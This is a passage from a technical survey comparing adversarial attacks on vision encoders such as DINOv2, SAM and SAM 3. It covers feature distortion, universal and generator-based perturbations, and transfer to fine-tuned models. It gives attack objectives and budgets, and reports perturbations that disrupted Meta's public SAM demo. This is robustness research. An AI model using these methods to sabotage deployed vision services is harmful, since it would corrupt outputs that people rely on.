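On undefended encoders, feature distortion ruins segmentation about as thoroughly as a task-specific attack. In depth estimation, it does roughly half as much damage, or less. Most of the evidence comes from Kowalczuk et al. and Pulfer et al., who attacked frozen encoders with linear heads.

### Relative efficiency

Pulfer and colleagues compare the two kinds of attack with a measure they call relative efficiency:

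$$\eta = 100\times\frac{\text{score after feature distortion}-\text{clean score}}{\text{score after task-specific attack}-\text{clean score}}$$

Suppose a model's mIoU is 80 on clean images, 10 after a task-specific attack and 24 after a feature-distortion attack. The two attacks remove 70 and 56 points, so η is 56/70, or 80%. The formula also works for RMSE, where damage is the increase in error. The comparison is fair only if both attacks have the same perturbation budget.

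An attacker who has the head and the labels can also use the label-free perturbation, so the best possible task-specific attack does at least as much damage as any feature-distortion attack. An η above 100% therefore means that the task-specific attack used as the baseline was not optimal.

### Segmentation at 8/255

Kowalczuk and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a single linear layer for 50 epochs on each of the ADE20K, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes (street scene) datasets. When images differed in size, they cut each one into overlapping windows and averaged the class scores in the overlaps. They then ran EmbedAttack on the patch tokens and SegPGD on the segmentation loss, both for 20 steps at a budget of 8/255, so the attacks differ mainly in their objective. The last column gives η, calculated from their published scores.

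| Dataset | Encoder | Clean mIoU | EmbedAttack | SegPGD | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | DINOv2 ViT-S | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| ADE20K | DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 102% |
| ADE20K | DINO ViT-B | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Cityscapes | DINOv2 ViT-S | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Cityscapes | DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 96% |
| Cityscapes | DINO ViT-B | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 100% |
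| Pascal VOC | DINOv2 ViT-S | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 101% |
| Pascal VOC | DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 101% |
| Pascal VOC | DINO ViT-B | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 89% |

(The paper also tests a DINO encoder trained to resist EmbedAttack, which SegPGD still breaks.)

The three values above 100% mean little, because the scores have only two decimals and rounding could explain them. EmbedAttack and SegPGD differ clearly only on Pascal VOC with the older DINO encoder, where mIoU falls to 6 points under EmbedAttack and to almost zero under SegPGD.

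These scores are too low to show which attack is stronger. On Pascal VOC, labelling every pixel "background" would score 0.04, and EmbedAttack pushes DINOv2 below that, so the model must be mislabelling most of the background as well as the objects. On Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, labelling every pixel "road" would score about 0.02 if road covered a third of all pixels, and EmbedAttack leaves DINOv2 at 0.02 and 0.03. Both attacks destroy the output at 8/255, but one might do so with a much smaller budget than the other.

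### Segmentation at 40 dB

Pulfer and colleagues used fainter perturbations, which leave some of the segmentation intact. On Pascal VOC, their patch-token attack on DINOv2 reduced segmentation to 11.6 mIoU with ViT-S, compared with 9.2 for the task-specific attack (η = 97%), and to 7.5 mIoU with ViT-B, compared with 8.9 (η = 102%).

Ordinary image damage is much milder. The ViT-S model's mIoU was 61.0 when the pictures were turned upside down and 61.3 when they were shrunk to 98×98 pixels. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered mIoU by only 0.2 points.

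The difference between 97% and 102% is too small to interpret. Elsewhere in the same paper, a task-specific attack on the same encoder, dataset and PSNR leaves an mIoU of 11.8 instead of 9.2. This 2.6-point discrepancy, which the paper does not explain, is larger than the 1.4 points by which feature distortion beats the task-specific attack on ViT-B. If η were calculated using 11.8, it would be 100% on ViT-S. The safest conclusion is that the two attacks are about equally strong on DINOv2 at this budget.

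### Depth estimation

For depth estimation, Kowalczuk and colleagues trained linear heads on NYU Depth for 20 epochs, then compared EmbedAttack with DepthPGD, with both attacks limited to perturbations of 8/255. They report RMSE in metres.

| Encoder | Clean RMSE | EmbedAttack | DepthPGD | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 50% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 | 36% |
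| DINO ViT-B | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 57% |

On ViT-S, EmbedAttack raises the depth error by 1.05 metres and DepthPGD raises it by 2.11 metres, so EmbedAttack does about half as much damage. On ViT-B, the increases are 0.83 and 2.28 metres, so EmbedAttack does 36% as much damage as DepthPGD.

Silva and colleagues found a similar gap with different label-free attacks. Relative to the same DepthPGD scores, their attention attack has an η of 48% on ViT-S and 39% on ViT-B, and their embedding attack has 45% and 27%. All the label-free attacks in the two papers do less damage to depth on ViT-B than on ViT-S, while DepthPGD does more. ViT-B has twice as many feature values per token, so a feature-distortion attack has more directions in which it can distort the features without affecting the head. But segmentation doesn't follow this pattern, because the patch-token attack of Pulfer and colleagues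 left a lower mIoU on ViT-B than on ViT-S.

Depth maps may be nearly useless even at an η of 50%. Belousov and colleagues measured depth error on unattacked images that they had deliberately degraded, using DINOv2 ViT-S with a different head. Converting the images to grey and quantising them coarsely gave an RMSE of 1.53, and the same treatment reduced classification accuracy on another dataset from 94.9% to 30.9%. Dithering the grey images, which replaces shades with patterns of dots, raised the RMSE to 1.85 and lowered classification accuracy to 5.1%. EmbedAttack's RMSE of 1.54 is therefore about as bad as the error after removing much of an image's recognisable content.

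This would also help explain why, across the three encoders, RMSE after EmbedAttack stays between 1.28 and 1.54 while RMSE after DepthPGD varies from 1.79 to 2.74. An attack that only makes the features uninformative should produce roughly the same error as guessing, which depends mainly on the scenes. An attack on the depth loss can also push the predicted depths in whichever direction makes the error largest. Much of the variation in η, from 36% to 57%, comes from differences in the DepthPGD results against which EmbedAttack is measured.

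The choice of tokens may also weaken EmbedAttack. The depth head takes each patch token joined to the class token, but for dense tasks Kowalczuk and colleagues distort only the patch tokens. Half of the depth head's input therefore changes only as a side effect, while DepthPGD can exploit both halves. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not try distorting both kinds of token for depth. It might not help, since distorting both made the segmentation attack of Pulfer and colleagues slightly weaker.

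### One perturbation, several tasks

Feature distortion has its clearest advantage when the attacker wants to break several systems with one image. Pulfer and colleagues ran each perturbed image through both a segmentation head and a classification head. On ViT-S, the patch-token attack reduced mIoU by 2.4 points less than the segmentation attack did, but it lowered classification accuracy to 0.1%, compared with 40.6% for the segmentation attack.

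Expressed as relative efficiency, the cross-task results are:

| Attack | Classification, ViT-S | Segmentation, ViT-S | Classification, ViT-B | Segmentation, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens | 100% | 97% | 100% | 102% |
| Classification loss | 100% | 85% | 100% | 93% |
| Segmentation loss | 58% | 100% | 55% | 100% |

Attacking the classification loss damages segmentation much more than attacking the segmentation loss damages classification, perhaps partly because of how mIoU counts errors. In Pulfer and colleagues' example images, the classification attack often changed the labels of objects but left their outlines almost unchanged. If a model outlines a dog perfectly but calls it a cat, the dog pixels count as errors for both classes, so mIoU can fall sharply even when the shapes are correct. An application that only needs outlines, such as cutting people out of their backgrounds,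 could therefore work much better under this attack than you would expect from an mIoU of 19.8. In the same examples, the segmentation attack failed to change the predicted class in three of six images.

Feature distortion also breaks image retrieval, where a system searches a collection for photographs of the same building. Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 ViT-S and lowered its mean average precision, the standard retrieval score, from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easiest set of queries.

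The evidence for depth is weaker. EmbedAttack is the same attack for segmentation and depth estimation, so one perturbation should damage both, but Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the two tasks on different photographs. They also didn't test how much a DepthPGD perturbation harms segmentation, or how much a perturbation made to attack segmentation harms depth estimation. For classification, they distorted the class token instead of the patch tokens, so their paper does not show a single perturbation damaging performance on all three tasks.

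### Encoders on which feature distortion falls short

Pulfer and colleagues extended the comparison to 18 encoders, which ranged from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights and were trained with seven methods. Averaged over classification and segmentation, feature distortion was nearly as effective as the task-specific attacks. It worked better on smaller models, which they attribute to those models' shorter feature vectors.

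The exceptions were two encoder families, MAE and I-JEPA, on which feature distortion did significantly less damage than the task-specific attacks. MAE is trained to rebuild hidden parts of images, and I-JEPA to predict the features of hidden regions from a visible one. Pulfer and colleagues don't explain the result. One guess is that because both methods train the encoder to fill in missing content, its features may carry a lot of detail that a linear head doesn't use. An attack that changes this detail would increase the feature distance without harming the task.

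The shortfall is not uniform within the MAE family. Their classification results for the ViT-B encoders allow a direct comparison:

| Encoder (ViT-B) | Clean accuracy | Feature distortion | Task-specific attack | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 105% |
| MAE | 71.5 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 99.5% |
| MSN | 85.8 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 94% |

The two attacks are practically equal on this version of MAE, so the shortfall must come from segmentation, the larger MAE encoders, or both.

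The I-JEPA result is also hard to separate from size, because the study included only two I-JEPA encoders, with about 630 million and 1 billion weights. But size alone does not stop feature distortion. The largest DINOv2 has 1.1 billion weights, and its retrieval score on the easiest queries still fell by over 90%, from 85.2 to 7.4, compared with a fall to 1.0 for the next size down. The training method therefore probably matters as well. The near-parity measured on DINOv2 may not apply to MAE or I-JEPA encoders, but the shortfall on those encoders is not reliable protection either, since a stronger objective might close it.

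### How strong are the segmentation yardsticks?

SegPGD and similar attacks maximise a loss averaged over pixels, while mIoU averages over classes. If three quarters of the pixels in Pascal VOC are background, they supply three quarters of the terms in the loss, but background is only one of the 21 classes in the score. A task-specific attack can therefore direct much of its optimisation at pixels that barely affect mIoU, and this alone could let a label-free attack match or beat it.

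EroSeg, a 2026 segmentation attack by Song and colleagues, reduces this mismatch. They found that attacking only the foreground pixels did more damage than attacking all pixels, and they give the foreground a weight of 0.7 and the background 0.3. They also found that attacking pixels the model classifies with a confidence of 1 has very little effect.

Ordinary PGD can underestimate the damage a stronger attack would do, and results on DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, give a rough idea of the gap. Ten steps of PGD lowered its mIoU on Pascal VOC from 76.2 to 8.6, while ten steps of EroSeg lowered it to below 3. PGD therefore did about 92% of EroSeg's damage, or slightly less. If the same ratio held for DINOv2, a feature-distortion attack that matched PGD would do about 92% of the damage EroSeg could do. However, it is unknown how much more damage EroSeg would do than PGD to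 a linear head on a vision transformer.

The measured damage depends heavily on which task-specific attack a researcher picks. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran seven such attacks on segmentation models built on frozen encoders. The table gives their DINO model's mIoU after each attack. The model appears to be a convolutional ResNet-50, not a vision transformer.

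| Attack | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| ASMA | 75.3 | 64.9 |
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| PGD | 12.1 | 7.8 |
| DDN | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| FMN | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| ALMA | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 0.2 |

All seven attackers know the task, yet ASMA hardly changes the Pascal VOC score and DAG reduces it to almost zero. A feature-distortion attack that reduced the score to 12.1 would have an η of 100% against PGD but 84% against DAG. DAG, ALMA, DDN and FMN normally search for a small perturbation that works instead of staying within a fixed cap, so some of them may have changed the images more than PGD did, and the scores don't cleanly rank the attacks. The comparison still shows that η is hard to interpret unless the paper names the reference attack and gives its settings.

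The choice of optimiser matters even when the budget is fixed. With perturbations capped at 3/255 (about 40 dB), Belousov and colleagues lowered DINOv2 ViT-S from 79.3 to 10.5 mIoU using PGD on the segmentation loss. SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, lowered it only to 21.3. SIA is designed to produce perturbations that survive resizing, flipping and similar changes, but its attacks are weaker on the untouched image. A paper that used SIA as its baseline would make feature distortion look stronger than the task-specific attack.

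### A much stronger attack on depth

DepthPGD is probably far too weak a baseline for depth estimation. With less than half of its budget, the direct RMSE attack by Belousov and colleagues produced an error of 6.41 metres on ViT-S. In an indoor scene, an error that large means that the model places many surfaces much farther away than they are, because placing a surface too close can never produce an error larger than its true distance.

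EmbedAttack raises the depth error on ViT-S by 1.05 metres, while the RMSE attack raises it by 5.86 metres. If the RMSE attack replaced DepthPGD as the yardstick, EmbedAttack's η would fall from 50% to about 18%. This is a rough estimate because the depth heads differ. The RMSE attack also had a smaller budget, which suggests that a fair comparison would lower η further.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) attacks DINOv2 depth models with a third loss, the average absolute difference between predicted and true depth. It runs ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on 648 NYU images, using the linear head that DINOv2's developers released. Because the losses differ, depth results from separate papers are hard to compare. Running all three attacks and a feature-distortion attack on the same released head, at the same budget, would show how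 large the gap is between feature distortion and the other three.

### Newer encoders, other heads and object detection

The near-parity result applies to linear heads. Pulfer and colleagues add an interpolation step and a convolution in their 18-encoder comparison, but these operations are also linear. A deeper decoder combines information from many patches and could correct some of the distorted ones or amplify the errors.

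The segmentation models of Çağatan and colleagues probably have a decoder more powerful than a linear layer. They reach 75.6 mIoU on Pascal VOC with a frozen SimCLR encoder, and Kowalczuk and colleagues found SimCLR's features too poor for decent segmentation with a linear layer. But Çağatan and colleagues attack these models only through the segmentation task. They test label-free perturbations on classification but not segmentation, so their results don't show whether a deeper decoder offers any protection from feature distortion.

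Image captioning and question answering offer some indirect evidence. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, which passes an image encoder's output to a large language model, by distorting only the encoder's features. At 40 dB, the CIDEr caption score fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 41.6% on open-ended questions about images and from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions. The language model is far deeper than any segmentation decoder, but it did not repair the damage, although its scores fell proportionally less on questions than on captions. η can't be calculated from these results because they don't include a task-specific attack for comparison.

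Nobody appears to have published a feature-distortion test on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. *DINOv3* (2025) uses the same kind of evaluation, with linear heads on frozen patch features, so the existing attacks should be easy to run on it. Its largest encoder, with 7 billion weights, scores 55.9 mIoU on ADE20K and 86.6 on Pascal VOC, with an RMSE of 0.309 on NYU Depth. These scores are for clean images, and high clean scores don't imply robustness. On ADE20K, for example, DINOv2 ViT-B had a higher clean score than the older DINO encoder but fell just as far under attack.

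For object detection, the available results on modern encoders come from task-specific attacks. Çağatan and colleagues attacked a detector with a frozen DINO encoder on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and lowered its mean average precision from 38.6 to between 11.1 and 21.7, depending on the attack. The closest label-free evidence is from 2018, when Naseer and colleagues distorted the features of an ImageNet classifier and more than halved a separate detector's precision at 8/255. Detectors built on current encoders are therefore probably vulnerable to feature distortion too, but there seems to be no published comparison of it with a task-specific attack on such a detector.

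## Perturbations that work for any prompt or any image

A linear segmentation head performs the same task every time it runs, whereas a promptable model segments whatever the user chooses. The user chooses after the attacker has altered the image, and can choose again as often as they like. The best-known promptable model is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023.

### How SAM answers a prompt

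SAM has three parts: a vision transformer that encodes the image, a prompt encoder that turns the user's points or boxes into vectors, and a light mask decoder that combines the two into a mask, which marks the pixels of one object. The image encoder does most of the computing, but it runs only once per image and never receives the prompt. The decoder can then reuse the image encoder's output, usually called the embedding, for many prompts with little extra computation.

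The decoder gives each pixel a score, and the pixels with positive scores form the mask. A mask has no class label, so a click on a dog returns the dog's outline but not the word "dog". A click on a sleeve could mean the sleeve, the shirt or the whole person, so SAM outputs three masks and predicts the quality of each. In "Segment Everything" mode, SAM places a grid of points over the image, runs the decoder for each point, then removes poor masks and duplicates.

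SAM's masks have no class labels, so mIoU for SAM usually means the average IoU over individual masks. Some papers compare the attacked mask with a human annotation, while others use the mask SAM produced for the clean image, which makes the clean score 100% by definition.

### Attacking one prompt

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ATTACK-SAM*, set out to erase the mask that SAM returns for a chosen click. They push the score $s_j$ of every pixel down to −10, a typical value for background:

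$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_j\big(\max(s_j,-10)+10\big)^2$$

A pixel with a score of 6 adds 256 to this loss, while a pixel at −10 or below adds nothing. The cut-off stops the attack from optimizing pixels that already count as background, much as SegPGD gives less weight to pixels that are already misclassified. With ten PGD steps at 8/255, the mIoU with the clean masks fell from 1 to 0.05, compared with 0.16 without the cut-off.

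They then tested the attacked images with different clicks:

| Clicks used to compute the perturbation | mIoU at a different click |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM draws its mask around the click, so a perturbation that erases one mask mainly affects that part of the image. Attacking more clicks spreads the damage, but it requires running the decoder for each click at every step. Going from 100 to 400 clicks quadruples the number of decoder runs but lowers mIoU by less than three points.

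### Attacking the embedding

SAM's output can be written as $g(f(x),p)$, where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the decoder and $p$ the prompt. Each prompt effectively turns the decoder into a different head on the same features. Not knowing the prompt is therefore much like not knowing the downstream task, and an attacker can handle both in the same way, by distorting $f(x)$ and ignoring everything after the encoder.

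Croce and Hein did this to the largest version of SAM, using their squared ℓ2 objective and 100 steps of APGD. They measured the damage on 100 validation images from ADE20K. For each class in an image except background, they kept the largest connected area if it covered at least 900 pixels, and placed a click at the point farthest from the area's border. This gave 589 mask-prompt pairs, about six per image, and they tested all the prompts for an image on the same perturbed copy.

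The mIoU with the human annotations fell from 59.86 on clean images to 16.71 at a budget of 1/255 and 7.33 at 8/255. The clean score is probably low partly because a single click is ambiguous, and SAM may segment a window where the annotation covers the whole building.

Even a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowers the score by 72% from its clean value. This budget keeps the PSNR above 48 dB, so the perturbation is much fainter than the 40 dB one that Pulfer and colleagues used on DINOv2.

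Croce and Hein don't compare their embedding attack with an attack on the masks, so their results don't show which is more efficient. At 8/255, their attack reduces SAM's score to 12% of its clean value without running the decoder. The 400-click attack of Zhang and colleagues reduces it to 10%. The images and reference masks differ, so this rough comparison only suggests that the two attacks do similar damage.

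They also attacked SEEM, a promptable model that accepts text and can label every pixel with one of 133 classes. In their example images, a budget of 1/255 was enough to change the predicted classes and spoil the masks for text prompts, although some original shapes were still recognisable.

### What survives

The perturbation doesn't depend on the prompt, but the damage can. Croce and Hein show examples of several prompt types:

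- In Segment Everything mode at 1/255, SAM still finds some of the largest areas of uniform colour. These disappear at larger budgets.
- Extra clicks rarely help. Even with four clicks on the object and four outside it, SAM generally fails to recover the correct mask, especially at 8/255.
- Box prompts often produce a nearly empty mask, or one that covers everything in the box except the object.
- If the box contains the entire image, SAM normally segments the background, and the attack cannot completely erase that mask.

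Boxes should make SAM harder to attack, because a box shows how far the object extends. A decoder that ignored the image and filled the box would score an IoU of 0.79 on a round object. The near-empty masks show that SAM does not reliably do this under attack.

A version of Segment Everything that uses more compute gives some protection by encoding several crops of the image separately and merging the results. On attacked images, it could sometimes still segment several objects, especially small ones. Croce and Hein suggest that the whole perturbation contributes to the distortion, so the part inside a crop is less effective. To counter this, they use a random crop in 80% of the PGD steps, with each side between 30% and 90% of the original length. Compared with the attack without random crops, this did more damage to the multi-crop version and slightly less to the standard one.

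### Hiding one region

Distorting the whole embedding ruins masks all over the image, which a user may notice. In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen, Li and Wang (2024) instead try to hide whatever lies inside a chosen rectangle, no matter where in the rectangle the user clicks. They place a regular grid of points in the rectangle and minimise Zhang and colleagues' loss, averaged over those points. This attack requires the decoder but not the exact location of the user's click.

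They tested it on 200 images, using the smallest SAM and rectangles one third as wide and high as the image. Each test used a random click in the rectangle and compared the result with SAM's clean mask. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the rectangle only | 20.56 | 10.48 | 4.28 | 3.69 |
| Grid of points | 2.99 | 1.75 | 1.52 | 1.27 |

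The grid matters most at small budgets. At 8/255, attacking only the centre works almost as well as using the grid, probably because two clicks in the same small rectangle often land on the same object. However, Zhang and colleagues found that an attack on one click left 42% at other clicks.

*Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model*, by Liu, Shen and Zhao (2024), uses a form of feature matching with an artificial guide image made from SAM's own masks. The attacker runs SAM once on the clean image, then enlarges each small region and fills it with one random colour, and divides each large region into a grid of differently coloured blocks. The attack then perturbs the image so that its embedding moves away from the clean image's embedding and towards the guide's. This should make SAM break up large objects and enlarge small ones.

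In the paper's component tests on the smallest SAM at 8/255, the full method reduced mIoU to 26.9, compared with 50.0 for the plain feature attack it builds on. Most of the improvement came from random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which lowered mIoU from 46.6 to 29.7 when added to a version that already had the map. Removing the map from the full method raised mIoU only to 30.3, although the map did increase, from 40% to 56%, the share of masks whose IoU fell to 10% or less.

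Every attack does less damage in this test, so the 50.0 doesn't necessarily contradict Croce and Hein's 7.33. Attack-SAM with many clicks, for example, leaves 68.1, compared with about 10 in its original paper. A resizing step between computing the perturbation and testing it may be the cause. That would also explain why random changes of scale help so much on the model under attack, where they would normally weaken an attack.

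### Tests on Meta's public service

Both groups also uploaded images to Meta's online SAM demonstration. Shen and colleagues hand-picked a few images and perturbed them at 8/255, using the smallest public SAM and a version of their attack designed to transfer between models. Some of these attacks succeeded, but the service was more robust than the downloaded models, and not every click in the target rectangle triggered the failure. They suggest that the service may preprocess images or use a defence. It may also run a different version of SAM.

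The Region-Guided Attack disrupted the service's point, box and Segment Everything outputs at 4/255, while most rival methods had little effect. The evidence is a set of selected example images, and neither paper reports a success rate. The tests therefore show that a perturbation can still work after the service processes the image, but not how often it does.

### One perturbation for every image

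A universal perturbation also removes the need to know the image. The attacker computes it once from a set of training images and adds it unchanged to any new picture. Croce and Hein sum their objective over $n$ training images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2^2$$

Croce and Hein scale each image's gradient to length 1 before adding the gradients, so that images whose embeddings have already moved far don't dominate this sum. The scaling also makes the square irrelevant, as it is for PGD on a single image.

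The attack uses 100 training images and draws a random batch of 10 at each step to keep the perturbation from overfitting the training set. The perturbation is fixed at 1024×1024 pixels, and the attack stretches it to fit each image. The perturbation used for the example images took 500 PGD steps at 8/255, or 5,000 gradient computations. On most images SAM then produced almost no masks, and on some it produced many small ones that matched no object. The effect was similar on images outside the training set.

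The ADE20K test used a shorter run of 100 steps and a 512×512 perturbation. The 100 training images came from ADE20K but did not overlap with the test images.

| Attack | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New perturbation for each image | 59.86 | 16.71 | 11.63 | 9.42 | 7.33 |
| One universal perturbation | 59.86 | 58.98 | 45.09 | 20.08 | 11.24 |

At 1/255 the universal perturbation does almost nothing. At 8/255 it does about as much damage as an image-specific attack at 2/255, so it must be roughly four times as large for the same effect. This is plausible because each image has its own most sensitive directions, and a single perturbation has to be a compromise between them.

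In exchange, the attacker saves computation. With batches of 10, the 100-step run takes 1,000 gradient computations, as many as attacking ten images separately. After that, attacking another image only requires adding the perturbation to it. Croce and Hein point out that people could use such perturbations to protect their own photographs from automatic processing.

### Computing a perturbation without images

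An attacker may not even need training images. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, feed the perturbation to the network by itself and make its activations as large as possible at every layer:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i\log\|F_i(\delta)\|_2$$

Here $F_i(\delta)$ is the output of layer $i$ when the input is the perturbation alone. The idea is that a pattern that strongly excites every layer will interfere with the features of any photograph it is added to. The objective contains no clean features, so it does not measure how far the perturbation moves a real image's features.

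They tested the method on classification, segmentation and depth estimation. It is the only universal attack described here that was tested on depth estimation. However, the networks they attacked were convolutional and trained for each task, and the attack used the task network's own activations. The results therefore don't show how much a perturbation computed on a shared encoder would damage depth estimation.

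*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* compares universal attacks on classification. Fast Feature Fool, an earlier data-free method from the same research group, had an average success rate of 49% across six encoders. The original universal attack of 2017, which uses images, had 46%. The best method in the comparison that perturbed the whole image had 56%, so leaving out the images seems to weaken the attack only slightly.

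### Training a generator

That best method is AdvEncoder, the attack that *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* introduces. It optimises the weights of a second network, called a generator, and not the pixels of the perturbation directly. The generator receives one fixed random input and outputs a single perturbation, which the attack adds to every training image. Training has three aims:

1. Make each perturbed image's features less similar to its own clean features than to those of other images.
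2. Change the image's high-frequency content, such as edges and fine texture.
3. Keep the perturbation small.

The second aim adds less information than it appears to. If the frequency filter is linear, as such filters usually are, the change in an image's high-frequency content is just the high-frequency content of the perturbation. The term then doesn't depend on the image or the encoder, and it rewards any fine-grained noise. It may still guide the search towards patterns that encoders are sensitive to, and it helped in the paper's tests.

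At a budget of 10/255, the attack's average success rate on classification ranged from 61% to 88% across 14 kinds of encoder. It also damaged image retrieval. The paper contains no test on segmentation or depth estimation, and all the encoders in its main tests are small convolutional networks.

The 2026 method by Lei and colleagues, which makes unknown classifiers give an image the label of a chosen threat image, trains a different sort of generator. It takes the image itself as input and outputs a perturbation made for that image. With $x_t$ the threat image and $G$ the generator, training minimises

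$$2\,\|f(x+G(x))-f(x_t)\|_2+\|G(x)\|_2$$

After training, a new image takes one pass through the generator, whereas PGD has to run the encoder forwards and backwards at every step.

They compared the generator with a single shared perturbation optimised for the same goal. Averaged over seven encoders, the table shows how often the classifier gave the threat image's label:

| Classification dataset | Shared perturbation | Generator |
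|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 99.98% |
| STL-10 | 76.1% | 99.9% |
| Animals-10 | 9.1% | 99.97% |

A shared perturbation is much better suited to pushing features away than to pulling them to one point. Any large movement is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack has to move each image in a different direction to reach the threat image, because images start at different places in feature space.

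The near-perfect scores call for caution because the paper gives no value for ε, so they can't be compared with results from attacks at 8/255. The paper also reports that the perturbations become noticeable when the attack puts more weight on matching features, and that images look clearly different without the penalty on perturbation size. A tight cap on ε would have prevented both effects.

Lei and colleagues tested classification and retrieval, including on a vision transformer and CLIP, but no dense task. Their results give little evidence about whether the attack could make a segmentation model output the threat image's label map, which would require a match at every position. Research on defences has the same gap, since *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* also evaluates mainly classification.

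### SAM 2 and video

SAM 2 extends promptable segmentation to video. The user marks an object, usually in the first frame, and the model follows it through later frames. For each frame, it combines the current embedding with the stored prompt and a memory bank of features from earlier frames.

These additions make older attacks much weaker. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested DarkSAM, a universal attack on the original SAM, at 10/255 on two video datasets. The attack lowered SAM's mIoU by 98% of its clean value but SAM 2's by only 22%. A perturbation computed on the first frame and added to all later ones did not degrade SAM 2 much, even at 32/255.

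They also found that attacking one frame in the middle of a video had little effect, because the memory still held clean features, but disturbing the features of earlier frames impaired the current mask. An attacker therefore has a reason to perturb every frame, which takes little computation with a universal perturbation.

Their attack, UAP-SAM2, combines three aims. It makes the object's pixels look like background to the decoder, moves each frame's embedding away from its clean version, and makes the embeddings of consecutive frames differ from each other. To avoid depending on one prompt, it divides the frame into regions and places a random prompt in each. This is a hybrid and not a pure feature-distortion attack, because the first aim uses the decoder and a mask of the object. (As printed, the first loss has to fall and the other two have to rise, so anyone adding them together must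 change some of the signs.)

At 10/255, the universal perturbation reduced SAM 2's average mIoU to between 34 and 49 on video, depending on the version and the type of prompt, and to between 35 and 53 on single images. SAM 2 therefore kept far more of its output than SAM did in Croce and Hein's test, although the datasets differ. Memory can't be the whole reason, since it doesn't help on a single image. Zhou and colleagues suggest that SAM 2's newer architecture and more varied training data also make it more robust.

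Box prompts did not consistently protect SAM 2 in the video tests. Under attack, one version of the model had a higher mIoU with boxes than with points, while the other two had a lower mIoU with boxes.

### SAM 3 and text prompts

SAM 3 accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow bus", and segments every object that matches it. A detector first estimates whether the concept is present in the frame. The image encoder still runs without the prompt, and its features go to both the detector and the component that tracks objects through a video. Distorting those features should therefore, in principle, affect the output for every prompt.

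Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* that feature attacks become less effective when the prompt carries more information, and that existing attacks on SAM and SAM 2 lose much of their strength across different prompt types. They ran three such attacks on SAM 3 and found that mIoU fell along with the detector's confidence that the object was present.

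Their own attack, AdvPCS, targets that confidence with one universal perturbation, which pushes the detector's presence scores towards a negative value for both the whole frame and individual candidate objects. The attack covers text, point and box prompts together and concentrates on those that are hardest to defeat. For text, a language model rewrites the phrase in several ways, and the attack uses the version with the highest presence score. Another term in the attack's objective disrupts the tracker's memory from frame to frame.

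With text prompts on SA-CO, SAM 3's own dataset, mIoU fell as follows:

| Model | Video, clean | Video, attacked | Images, clean | Images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 68.48 | 0.00 | 87.54 | 0.07 |
| SAM 3.1 | 68.73 | 1.32 | 72.65 | 0.61 |
| E-SAM3 | 73.52 | 12.50 | 75.06 | 11.19 |

Box prompts were harder to attack, so AdvPCS gives them extra weight. The difficulty fits the idea that a box supplies information the perturbation cannot remove.

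*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) independently identifies the same weak point, SAM 3's decision about whether a concept is present. Its universal perturbation targets this decision and beat every rival attack on five image benchmarks. Combining several prompts, fine-tuning the head and filtering over time did not restore robust segmentation without drawbacks.

One presence decision controls whether SAM 3 returns any mask for a phrase, which makes it an obvious target for an attacker who can run the detector. An attacker who knows only the encoder can't target that decision directly, and can only change the features by a large amount and hope this lowers the detector's confidence.

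## Transfer to models fine-tuned from the attacked encoder

In most of the experiments so far, the victim ran the same encoder the attacker had downloaded. But many developers fine-tune the encoder on their own data, so the perturbation has to work on weights the attacker has never seen. Feature distortion usually still works after light adaptation. When a developer fine-tunes every weight, the published results range from almost no damage to almost complete failure of the victim's model.

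### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and adapters

In full fine-tuning, the developer starts from the public weights and lets training change all of them. This is expensive for large encoders, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

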